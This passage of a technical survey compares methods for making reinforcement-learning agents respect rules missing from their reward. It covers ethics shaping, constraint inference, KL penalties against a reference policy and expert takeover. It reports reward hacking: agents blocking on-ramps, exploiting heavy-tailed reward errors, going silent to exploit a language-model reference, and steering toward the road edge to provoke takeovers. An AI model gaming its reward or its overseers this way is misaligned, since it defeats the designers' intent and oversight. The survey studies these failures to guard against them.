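The weakness of all three experiments is that the "human" records came from rules that Wu and Lin wrote themselves. Their simulated drivers avoid cats first and other cars second, and the experiment counts how many cats the agent hits. This shows that the agent can learn a rule that is certain to be in the data, but not that records of real drivers contain the rule or that real drivers would prioritise avoiding a cat over avoiding another car.

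The method may also need more outside knowledge than its description suggests. Wu and Lin report the best results over several settings, including the values of the weights c_n and c_p. To choose these weights well, a designer has to measure how often the agent breaks the rule, which requires an explicit statement of the rule.

### A penalty that shrinks as it works

Because D compares the current policies, the penalty for an action falls as the agent takes it less often. In the two-route maze, for example, suppose that the choice of route is a single action, people take the short route 2% of the time, T is 1 and there is no bonus (c_p = 0). Before penalties, the short route is still worth 7 and the clean route 3.

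An agent that is certain to take the short route has the largest possible divergence, ln(1/0.02) = 3.91, so with c_n at 1 the penalty can never close the 4-point gap. With c_n at 2, the same agent loses 7.8 points and starts to move away from the short route. The penalty shrinks as the agent becomes less likely to take that route, and the two balance when the short route is worth about 3.5 and the agent's policy gives it a probability of 62%.

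The agent in Wu and Lin's experiments uses these probabilities only for the comparison with people. It acts by picking the highest-valued action, apart from occasional random exploration, so with c_n at 2 it would settle on the forbidden route. The clean route becomes better only when c_n exceeds about 3.1, the weight at which the penalty is 4 points when the routes are tied. A fixed penalty just above 4 would have the same effect and would not fade. This problem barely arises in Grab a Milk, where a small penalty is enough.

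With more than two actions, the penalty can also stop abruptly. Suppose the robot beside the baby now moves down 97% of the time and right 2.1% of the time. D is still 0.47, almost entirely because the robot prefers "down" more strongly than people do, which has nothing to do with the baby. The penalty disappears once the robot's probability of moving right falls below 2%. Any exploratory move to the right then raises the value of that action again, until the penalty returns.

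The usual convergence proofs for SARSA and Q-learning assume that the reward function stays fixed during learning. In Wu and Lin's method, every update to the Q-values changes the reward, and they present learning curves but no convergence proof. The invariance theorem does not apply either, because the added term is not a difference of potentials.

Because this bonus depends on the agent's policy, it stops once the agent takes the action as often as people do. This limits the harm from loops like the one a fixed bonus caused with the bicycle, but it does not rule them out. The state in Grab a Milk consists only of the robot's coordinates, so the term cannot distinguish a crying baby from one the robot has already comforted.

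### Few records, and records of bad behaviour

Ethics shaping has no effect in states with no recorded human behaviour, because all four moves get a human probability of 25%, which lies between the thresholds. The agent then follows the task reward alone. This is likely to happen in emergencies that people rarely encounter.

A single record of human behaviour can be worse than none. Wu and Lin set the confidence level C to 0.95, so each extra vote for an action multiplies its probability relative to the others by 0.95/0.05 = 19. After one person has passed through a state and moved down, "down" has a probability of 86% and each of the other three moves has a probability of 4.5%. Because 4.5% is below the threshold τ_n of 5%, those three moves count as moves that people avoid, even though only one person has been observed in that state.

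More records don't fix this, because the formula depends on the difference between vote counts, not their ratio. If 40 people went down and 38 went up, "up" is rated 361 times less likely than "down", although both are clearly acceptable. Wu and Lin shift the votes in each state so that they average zero, but this doesn't change the relative probabilities. A designer would have to scale the votes down as well, or choose a C much closer to 0.5.

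The method also relies on most recorded behaviour being ethical. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, the second threshold gives the agent a bonus for speeding. Wu and Lin answer that the records should come from people with many different goals, so that biases tied to one goal average out. They add that keeping only recent records can let the human policy follow changing norms. Neither measure helps with a bad habit that people share whatever their goal. An agent could easily learn Wu and Lin's own example of unethical behaviour, walking past an injured person to save time, from records of a busy street.

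### Demonstrations as potentials

Other researchers use records of people doing the agent's own task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (2015), Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues build a potential from such demonstrations. A state-action pair has a high potential if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state. They aim to reduce the large number of attempts an agent needs before it performs well.

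*Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) describes a potential over actions that can handle a robot's continuous movements. The potential comes from generative models that learn the distribution of the demonstrations. Because it depends on the action, it needs the same correction as look-ahead advice.

*D-Shape* (2022) uses a potential over states, so it needs no correction. It requires only one demonstration, which can be suboptimal and can omit the demonstrator's actions. At each step, D-Shape adds an upcoming state from the demonstration to the agent's observation as a goal, and a potential-based term rewards the agent for approaching that state.

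A method that preserves the optimal policy lets the agent eventually outperform a clumsy demonstrator, which is useful for ordinary tasks. But if a person demonstrates a longer route through a maze to avoid violating a constraint, the agent eventually abandons that route, because the method doesn't distinguish a deliberate detour from a clumsy one.

### Inferring a rule from the reward that experts give up

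Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from expert behaviour. If a competent person gives up reward, they are probably following a rule that the reward omits. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world a lion occupies it, and the simulator where the agent trains does not include the lion. An agent that sees the expert take the longer way can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge, even though it doesn't know why.

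This inference can show whether an expert avoided an action because of a rule or because it was inconvenient, which Wu and Lin's records of aimless walking can't do. If the action would have earned the expert more reward, inconvenience does not explain why the expert avoided it. This reasoning requires a reward that correctly describes the expert's goal.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the inference precise. They assume that the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to its return, so better routes are more likely but none is certain. In the maze, without any constraint, the clean route has a probability of

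e³ / (e⁷ + e³) = 0.018

Without a constraint on the cell, the chance that all five demonstrations take the clean route is about 2 in a billion. Forbidding the cell removes the short route and raises that probability to 1. The algorithm adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Scobee and Sastry tested it on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking round an obstacle.

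If even one demonstration out of a hundred crosses the forbidden cell, forbidding that cell gives the whole set a probability of 0, so the algorithm cannot learn the constraint. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations with no violations. This requirement rules out most everyday records, including data like Wu and Lin's, in which simulated people break a rule about one time in twenty.

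A second difficulty is that constraints can fit the demonstrations while forbidding too much. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that banning every state outside the demonstrations is a trivial solution. Such a ban would leave the agent able only to retrace the expert's steps. Researchers therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the expert's behaviour, but this choice reflects a preference for simple rules that nothing in the demonstrations supports.

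Anwar and colleagues extended the method beyond small grids by replacing the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network that outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed) for each state and action. Training alternates between two steps. First, the agent learns to maximise its reward while keeping its expected cost under the current network very low. Then the program adjusts the network to give higher outputs for the expert's behaviour and lower ones for the agent's. An extra term pushes all outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

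In the bridge example, the agent first takes the lower bridge. The expert never does, so the network lowers its output there, and in the next round the agent has to find another route. This works in a simulator, but the agent has to violate the constraint during training for the network to learn it. Anwar and colleagues also found that learned constraints could transfer to agents with different bodies or rewards.

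### SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, dispense with an explicit constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, asks only how closely a state resembles those in the demonstrations. A classifier outputs a probability φ that the state comes from the demonstrations, and the agent learns from a mixture of two rewards:

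R = φ · r + (1 − φ) · ln φ

The agent mostly receives the task reward r in familiar states and ln φ, which is never positive, in unfamiliar ones. For a step with a task reward of 1, the mixed reward is 0.89 at φ = 0.9 and −1.09 at φ = 0.2. The ln φ term therefore replaces some of the task reward, whereas a shaping term would be added to the full task reward.

SafeQIL also sets a soft ceiling on Q-values. For each state outside the demonstrations, it finds the closest demonstrated state and penalises any Q-value above that of the expert's action there. Without this ceiling, a high task reward in an unexplored area could outweigh the doubt about its safety. Another term trains the Q-values directly on the demonstrations.

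Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded people controlling simulated robots by keyboard in four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of robots among hazards. Each algorithm received 40 demonstrations per task, none of which incurred any safety cost. The comparison included SAC, a standard algorithm that ignores the rules, and SAC-GAIL, which rewards the agent purely for resembling the demonstrator. VICRL is a version of the constraint-learning approach that estimates a distribution over possible constraints. The table gives average reward, then safety cost, per episode after training, over three training runs:

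| Task | Human | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 |
| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 |

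SafeQIL reduced cost by 30% to 93% compared with SAC, and its cost was lower than that of Anwar and colleagues' method on every task. It compared much less well with the human demonstrators, matching their reward only on the circling task, where VICRL earned almost as much reward with less than a fifth of SafeQIL's cost. On the button and box tasks, SafeQIL's average reward was negative, so it avoided violations largely without doing the task. The demonstrators did all four tasks at zero cost, so the rules themselves don't explain SafeQIL's failure.

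The button result is also unstable, with the cost of 70.1 having a standard deviation of 73.0 across the three runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros rank the algorithms by the percentage of cost removed per percentage of reward lost. On this task, SAC-GAIL scores slightly higher than SafeQIL on average results, 0.68 against 0.64. SafeQIL scores higher only in a second calculation that penalises variation between runs.

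SafeQIL was also tested on the goal task with its parts removed one at a time. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34.2 to 45.0 and the reward fell to 1.1. Training without the direct use of demonstrations produced a cautious agent with a cost of 8.4 and a reward of −3.7. Removing the ceiling on Q-values lowered the average cost to 29.0, but the costs varied much more between runs.

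Wu and Lin expected ethical decisions to become clearer as more human data came in. SafeQIL's results do not bear this out:

| Demonstrations | Goal task, reward / cost | Box task, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.3 / 34.2 | −0.6 / 57.2 |
| 80 | 3.2 / 29.5 | −3.4 / 58.1 |
| 160 | 11.3 / 34.1 | −2.6 / 100.1 |
| 320 | 6.6 / 43.9 | −1.7 / 77.3 |

On both tasks the cost was higher with 320 demonstrations than with 40, although the figures are noisy because each setting had only three runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrators' habits drifted over several days of recording, so that they took conflicting actions in similar states, but they did not test this. Everyday records from thousands of people would presumably conflict more than these demonstrations did.

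Like ethics shaping, SafeQIL is limited by treating rarity as a sign of danger. The forty safe demonstrations contain no violations, so a harmless state that nobody visited looks much like a hazardous one. The agent also has to enter unfamiliar states during training to learn that they carry a penalty.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to obtain examples of constraint violations without anyone committing one. Their program learns how the system moves from expert demonstrations, then uses this model to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. It treats these as likely violations because the expert could have taken them but didn't. It also requires the learned constraint to account for every point where the expert stops short of a higher reward.

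Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated control tasks, their method learns more accurate constraints and produces safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, while using only safe demonstrations. The inference still assumes that the expert's behaviour is close to the best the rules allow. A person at a keyboard often lacks the skill to find a better path, and the program could then forbid that path even though it breaks no rule.

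## Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

If a program can calculate how likely a trusted policy is to take each action, it can subtract reward whenever the agent behaves differently, whatever the reason. The designer therefore does not have to work out which rules the trusted policy follows. This policy, usually called the reference or base policy, can be a person, an expert controller or a model of either.

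### The penalised objective

In the standard form of this penalty, the agent receives at each step

r(s, a) − β ln [ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

Here π is the agent's policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The agent loses reward for actions it takes more often than the reference policy does, and gains reward for actions it takes less often. The log ratio averaged over the agent's own choices is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Wu and Lin also use. Unlike theirs, this penalty has no thresholds, so every departure from the reference policy counts toward it.

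For a single decision, a formula gives the best policy under this objective:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = β ln [π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + β ln Z. Substitute this into the expected penalised reward of an arbitrary policy π, and the reference probabilities cancel:

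β ln Z − β Σ π(a) ln [ π(a) / π*(a) ]

The first term does not depend on the agent's choices. The sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is 0 when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than π*.

In the two-route maze, the short route is worth 7 with one violation and the clean route is worth 3. If the choice of route is a single decision, the agent's best policy takes the short route with these probabilities:

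| Reference policy's chance of the short route | Agent's chance, β = 4 | Agent's chance, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 4-point gap multiplies the odds of a violation by e^(4/β), which is 2.7 at β = 4 and 55 at β = 1. At β = 0.4 the factor is about 22,000, so the agent commits a violation 69% of the time if the reference policy commits it once in 10,000 decisions. If the reference policy never takes the short route, the agent's probability of taking it stays at 0, because the log ratio would make the penalty infinite.

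The penalty also cannot reduce the agent's violation rate below the reference policy's when breaking the rule earns more reward. The agent in the first row breaks the rule at least 2% of the time however large β is, whereas a fixed penalty above 4 would make the clean route strictly better. Like ethics shaping, a penalty on the log ratio discourages harmless actions that people rarely take.

Some other measures of distance don't protect against actions that the reference policy never takes. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.1, the maze agent could take the forbidden route almost 10% of the time even if the reference policy never did. Cohen and colleagues prove that the only actions this kind of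 limit makes more likely are those that maximise the reward, which in the maze means the violation.

### Actions or the states they lead to

A penalty on action probabilities can miss small departures that add up. Suppose a reference policy walks along a line, stepping left or right with equal probability, and the agent steps right 60% of the time. The divergence between their actions is only 0.02 at every step. After 100 steps, the agent is at least 20 cells to the right of its starting point about half the time, compared with about 3% of the time for the reference policy. The divergence between their positions is then 2, a hundred times larger. If a forbidden area begins 20 cells to the right, comparing positions gives a better warning than comparing actions.

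*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that when an agent in a simulator of diabetes patients gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy, its actions stayed close to that policy's, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The paper proposes penalising differences from the reference policy's occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

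Their experiments train agents on a proxy reward and then measure the true reward, which represents what the designer wants. The five environments are:

- Traffic control, where the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on total commuting time. An agent trained on the proxy alone blocks motorway on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.
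- Pandemic mitigation, where the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- Glucose monitoring, where the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- A chatbot, where a small model of human preferences supplies the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- A gridworld from Leike and colleagues in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

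Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence (χ²), which more severely penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy, and subtract its square root from the reward. In the maze, suppose the agent takes the short route half the time. If the reference policy takes it 2% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.3 and the square root of χ² is 3.4. If the reference policy takes it 0.01% of the time, the KL divergence rises only to 3.9, but the square root of χ² rises to 50.

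This choice comes from a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and measure both gains over the reference policy in standard deviations. If ρ is positive and the agent does nothing that the reference policy never does, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ]

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out a decrease in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments the bound can never rise above zero, even though a better policy exists.

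The requirement of a positive correlation excludes violations like the one in the maze. Suppose each violation reduces the true reward by 10 points, so that the short route has a true reward of −3. The short route then has the higher task reward but the lower true reward, and the correlation between the two rewards is −1 for any reference policy that sometimes takes each route. The guarantee is useful for rules that people break only in situations they seldom enter. It does not cover a rule if breaking it already increases the task reward in ordinary behaviour, unless other differences between states make the overall correlation positive.

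An occupancy measure has no simple formula in a large environment, so the program has to estimate the divergence. It trains a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy, and subtracts more reward where the network is more certain that it is looking at the agent. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

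| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.2 | −58.4 | – | 7.1 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.7 | −54.7 | – | 9.1 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | – | 6.9 |
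| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | – | 9.2 |
| *Reference policy itself* | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| *Agent trained on the true reward* | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 | – | 8.5 |

The chatbot has no separate results for states because a single reply is a single decision, for which the two kinds of penalty coincide.

Every penalty prevented the collapse in the first row. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, agents penalized only for differences in actions ended up about as good as the reference policy. Penalizing differences in states as well as actions recovered 86% of the possible improvement in the glucose task. In the pandemic task, the best penalty recovered only about a fifth.

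Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that occupancy penalties consistently outperform action penalties. This holds for the occupancy penalties that compare states and actions together, but in the traffic task neither version that compares states alone beat the action penalties, and one of them varied enormously between runs. The figures also use the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward, and a designer with only the proxy could not identify that strength. None of the figures is a count of violations, because the true reward combines the task with everything the proxy leaves out.

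### Rare, extreme errors in the reward

A reference penalty relies on the reward being roughly right for behaviour close to the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a few extreme errors in the reward can make the penalty fail. In its analysis, the reward is the sum of the true value V and an error X, and X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

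An agent can exploit these errors by occasionally aiming for an outcome with a huge reward. Suppose that under the reference policy, a reward of at least t has a probability of 1/t². The agent raises this probability to 10/t, which adds about 10 to its average reward. The KL divergence is less than 0.1 at t = 1,000 and less than 0.0002 at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty approaches zero while the gain stays the same. If the reward had a light tail, with a probability of e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 however large t was.

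Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence but are no better than the reference policy in true value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best penalised policy becomes arbitrarily good as β shrinks. They also argue informally that capping the divergence would not help, because an agent under a cap can gain more reward by making its rare errors more extreme than by doing the task well.

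The first result shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow without limit, in which case the true value might still rise. They also tested two chatbot reward models for heavy tails and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring nonsense supported this finding, since producing the best example 1% of the time would require a divergence of more than 13 but raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

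The problem can't arise when the reward is bounded, as in the maze, where no route is worth more than 7. It could arise if a learned model with no upper limit on its output rated the safety of actions, because one extremely high rating might outweigh everything else. Clipping the ratings would be a simple precaution.

### A reference policy learned by imitation

A program can rarely query a real person's action probabilities, so the reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. Even if people never take the forbidden route, a model trained on a limited number of their choices should not rule it out, and might give it a probability of 0.1%. At β = 0.5, the maze agent would then take that route 75% of the time. Its divergence from the model would be only 4.6, even though its divergence from the people would be infinite.

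Cohen and colleagues prove that more data does not reliably solve this for an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the recorded behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. For each such program, a second one behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximising the agent's reward. Both fit the records equally well, so the imitator can favour the first only because it is shorter. If describing the event and the reward takes little extra code, the imitator must assign the switch a non-negligible probability. The agent can then wait for the event, follow the second program and incur only a small, one-off penalty.

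Extra records help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly, so the divergence that a designer could safely allow barely increases. No real system is this ideal imitator, so the theorem matters in practice only if trained networks are also slow to rule out simple behaviour.

One experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, as the reference policy. The agent played a teacher and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive it sounded. Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. A constant penalty weight β was hard to tune because the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a high-scoring strategy or never learned one. The experiment therefore gave the agent a fixed KL divergence budget of 10 or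 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for each conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to leave its turns empty. The student then left its turns empty too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the empty turns left room for many more turns. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

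A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an agent always do something that the reference policy does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often, so they infer that the agent was exploiting Mixtral's imperfect model of people. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the unmodified Mixtral's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. However, the agent's silence broke no stated rule, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the models were too weak to test the theorem directly.

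A proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give the forbidden route probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 2%. The pessimistic imitator gives it 0 and the clean route 98%, and asks a person for help with the remaining 2% probability. If the true model of the person is in the set, an action that the person never takes gets probability 0, and any finite penalty then excludes it. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large model, so the proposal is untested. An agent trained with it would also sometimes stop and wait for a person, though less often over time.

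### An expert that takes over

A penalty in the reward does not stop an agent from breaking rules while it is learning. An expert who supervises the training can prevent this by taking control when the agent is about to make a mistake. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) use the expert's action probabilities to decide when the expert should take over. The agent acts if the expert would take the agent's proposed action with a probability of at least η; otherwise, the expert chooses the action.

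This arrangement gives the agent a reason to behave badly. In the maze, suppose an expert blocks every attempt to enter the forbidden cell and walks the agent along the clean route. If the agent keeps the reward for the expert's walk, it has no incentive to learn the route. Peng and colleagues therefore count the takeovers and set a limit of 20 per episode. Each takeover incurs a penalty whose weight rises when takeovers exceed the limit, adapting during training as a Lagrange multiplier does. A second learning rule raises the Q-values of the expert's corrective actions and lowers those of the agent's alternatives.

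They trained the agent on 100 simulated road layouts and tested it without the expert on 50 others. Each collision added 1 to the safety cost. The expert was another trained program, and the learning algorithm was SAC. These are averages over five training runs:

| Agent | Reward | Safety cost | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 392 | 1.26 | 86% |
| Full method | 388 | 0.56 | 85% |
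| Full method without the takeover charge | 38 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Full method without the task reward | 380 | 0.43 | 79% |
| SAC with a penalty for collisions | 346 | 8.68 | 68% |
| SAC with an adaptive penalty | 334 | 2.21 | 65% |
| Imitation of recorded expert driving | 362 | 0.13 | 57% |

Without the penalty for takeovers, the agent learned to steer straight for the edge of the road so that the expert would take over, and it could not drive at all without the expert. With the penalty, it nearly matched the expert's reward and had less than half the expert's safety cost. The imitating agent was even safer, partly because it drove at about 15 km/h, while the full method averaged 27.5 km/h. Takeovers alone carry a lot of information, since an agent that received no task reward still reached its destination 79% of the time.

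During training, the safety cost stayed close to zero. Peng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on failures in training, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05, it is at least 21 times the corresponding limit for the expert driving alone. The experimental results depend on a good expert. Replacing the expert with versions that completed only 60% or 30% of their drives raised the safety cost during training and produced worse agents.

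In a pilot with a human supervisor on one road layout, the agent reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, with a total training cost of about 6. Two constrained algorithms without a supervisor trained for 185,000 to 200,000 steps, and each had a total cost of more than 280. Much of that difference comes from the shorter training, but the supervised agent also had a lower cost per 1,000 steps, about 0.4 compared with at least 1.4 for the others.

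*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, in which the expert need only be a backup policy that can keep the agent safe, even if it can't do the task. SAILR estimates the risk of an unsafe outcome if the agent takes its proposed action before the backup policy takes over, and the risk if the backup policy acts at once. If the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes control. Because the rule compares two risks, the agent can still act in an already dangerous state if the backup policy would be no safer.

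SAILR applies a fixed penalty. The agent's training data record a reward of −1 for the blocked action and end the episode there, so the agent receives no reward for what the backup policy does next. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ending an episode early never raises the return by itself. In the maze, an agent whose second step triggers a takeover would have a return of −2, compared with 3 for the route without a takeover, and would learn to avoid that step.

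Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy, running without the backup, is almost as safe as the backup policy if the risk estimates are sound and training succeeds. The possible gap in safety grows with the length of the task. At γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 can add up to 0.1 to the probability of failure. The agent can also lose task reward, depending on the probability that the best policy would have triggered a takeover. If that probability is 1%, the agent can lose up to 2 points out of a maximum return of 100.

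The SAILR experiments used a simulated robot that earns reward for circling quickly but has to stay within a narrower area, and a running robot that has to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. In both tasks, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than three constrained algorithms. For the first robot, the backup policy simply braked, and the agents trained with it also did better after training than those trained with the constrained algorithms.

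For the running robot, one version of SAILR used a simple rule that predicted the height after the next action, and the others planned several steps ahead. The simple rule prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Agents trained with the versions that planned ahead stayed safe after training. Wagener and colleagues suspect that, with the simple rule, the agent could reach states where every available action triggered a takeover. The guarantee requires at least one acceptable action in each state, because otherwise the agent can gain by collecting reward on the way to a dangerous state, even after receiving the −1 penalty at the end.

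## Adjusting the choice of action instead of the reward

Policy shaping changes how likely the agent is to propose an action, whereas an expert who takes over replaces an action the agent has proposed. To use policy shaping, the designer needs a rule for converting outside information into a change in the agent's action probabilities.

### From labels to probabilities

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treat a trainer's "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best, whereas most earlier methods had turned it into a reward. Their algorithm, Advise, keeps a count Δ for every action in every state, equal to the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. C is the probability that a label is correct. As *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains, a C of 0.5 describes a trainer who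 labels at random, and a C of 1 describes one who never errs. The probability that an action is right, given only its own labels, is

C^Δ / [ C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ ]

With C at 0.8, a count of 1 gives 80%, a count of 3 gives 98% and a count of −1 gives 20%.

This formula assumes that the labels on one action say nothing about the others. Griffith and colleagues then assume that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind in each state, so an action can be right only if all the others are wrong. The feedback policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to

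C^Δ · (1 − C)^S

where S is the sum of the counts for all the other actions in that state. This feedback policy serves as Pr_c, the critique that the agent multiplies with its own probabilities.

Suppose a trainer in the two-route maze labels the short route "wrong" twice and the clean route "right" once. With C at 0.8, the short route has a weight of 0.8⁻² × 0.2 = 0.31 and the clean route has a weight of 0.8 × 0.2⁻² = 20. The feedback policy then gives the short route a probability of 1.5%, and an agent that had been taking that route 90% of the time now takes it 12% of the time.

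Each net label multiplies the odds of an action by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here. If the agent's probabilities are proportional to e^(Q/T), this equals adding T ln 4 to the action's Q-value, or about 1.4 points when the temperature T is 1. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that counting labels in effect converts them into values, which is correct for an agent of this kind. The advantage of Advise is that C determines how many points a label is worth, so the designer doesn't have to choose the number.

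Multiplying two policies is the best way to combine them if they are independent evidence about the same thing. When the task reward ignores a rule, they are evidence about different things, because the agent's experience shows which route earns more and the labels show which route is allowed. Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, which estimates the probability that each action is best. Once that probability reaches 99.99% for the short route, the three labels only reduce it to 99.4%, so the trainer would have to keep labelling for as long as the agent keeps learning.

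The single-best-action assumption also fits rules poorly, because most states allow several actions. For four moves with counts of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the feedback policy gives 89%, 5.5%, 5.5% and 0.3%, so it discourages two moves that have received only favourable labels. The formula that considers each action separately gives 98%, 80%, 80% and 20%, which is closer to what a rule requires. Griffith and colleagues enforced the assumption in their experiments by subtracting 10 points from the reward for any additional best action.

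### Labels in two small games

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer that knew the best action in every state. They compared it with three methods that first convert each label into a number. Reward shaping adds this number to the reward, action biasing adds it to the Q-value at the moment of choice, and control sharing sometimes hands the choice to the best-labelled action. The table shows average scores over 300 episodes, relative to a learner without labels, which counts as 0:

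| Method | Pac-Man, perfect labels | Frogger, perfect labels | Pac-Man, imperfect labels | Frogger, imperfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey, reports that Advise outperformed the other three methods. In Pac-Man, however, action biasing and reward shaping both scored higher than Advise when the labels came from the imperfect trainer. This trainer labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time.

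Reward shaping caused the same kind of loop as in the bicycle example. In Frogger, any label worth more than 1 point could trap the agent in a loop, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep the value at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost approached. The methods that convert labels into numbers also needed new settings for each game size. On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still sped up learning, while the other three methods had almost no effect because the influence of the labels faded too soon.

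Advise depends on a good estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit. An estimate of 1 made learning faster in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a bad policy when labels are rare. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise to learn from a crowd of trainers.

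All of these results measure how quickly an agent learns its task. The trainer always recommended the action that the reward already favoured, so the experiments don't show whether labels can make an agent follow a rule when doing so lowers its reward.

### Advice that the agent can cancel

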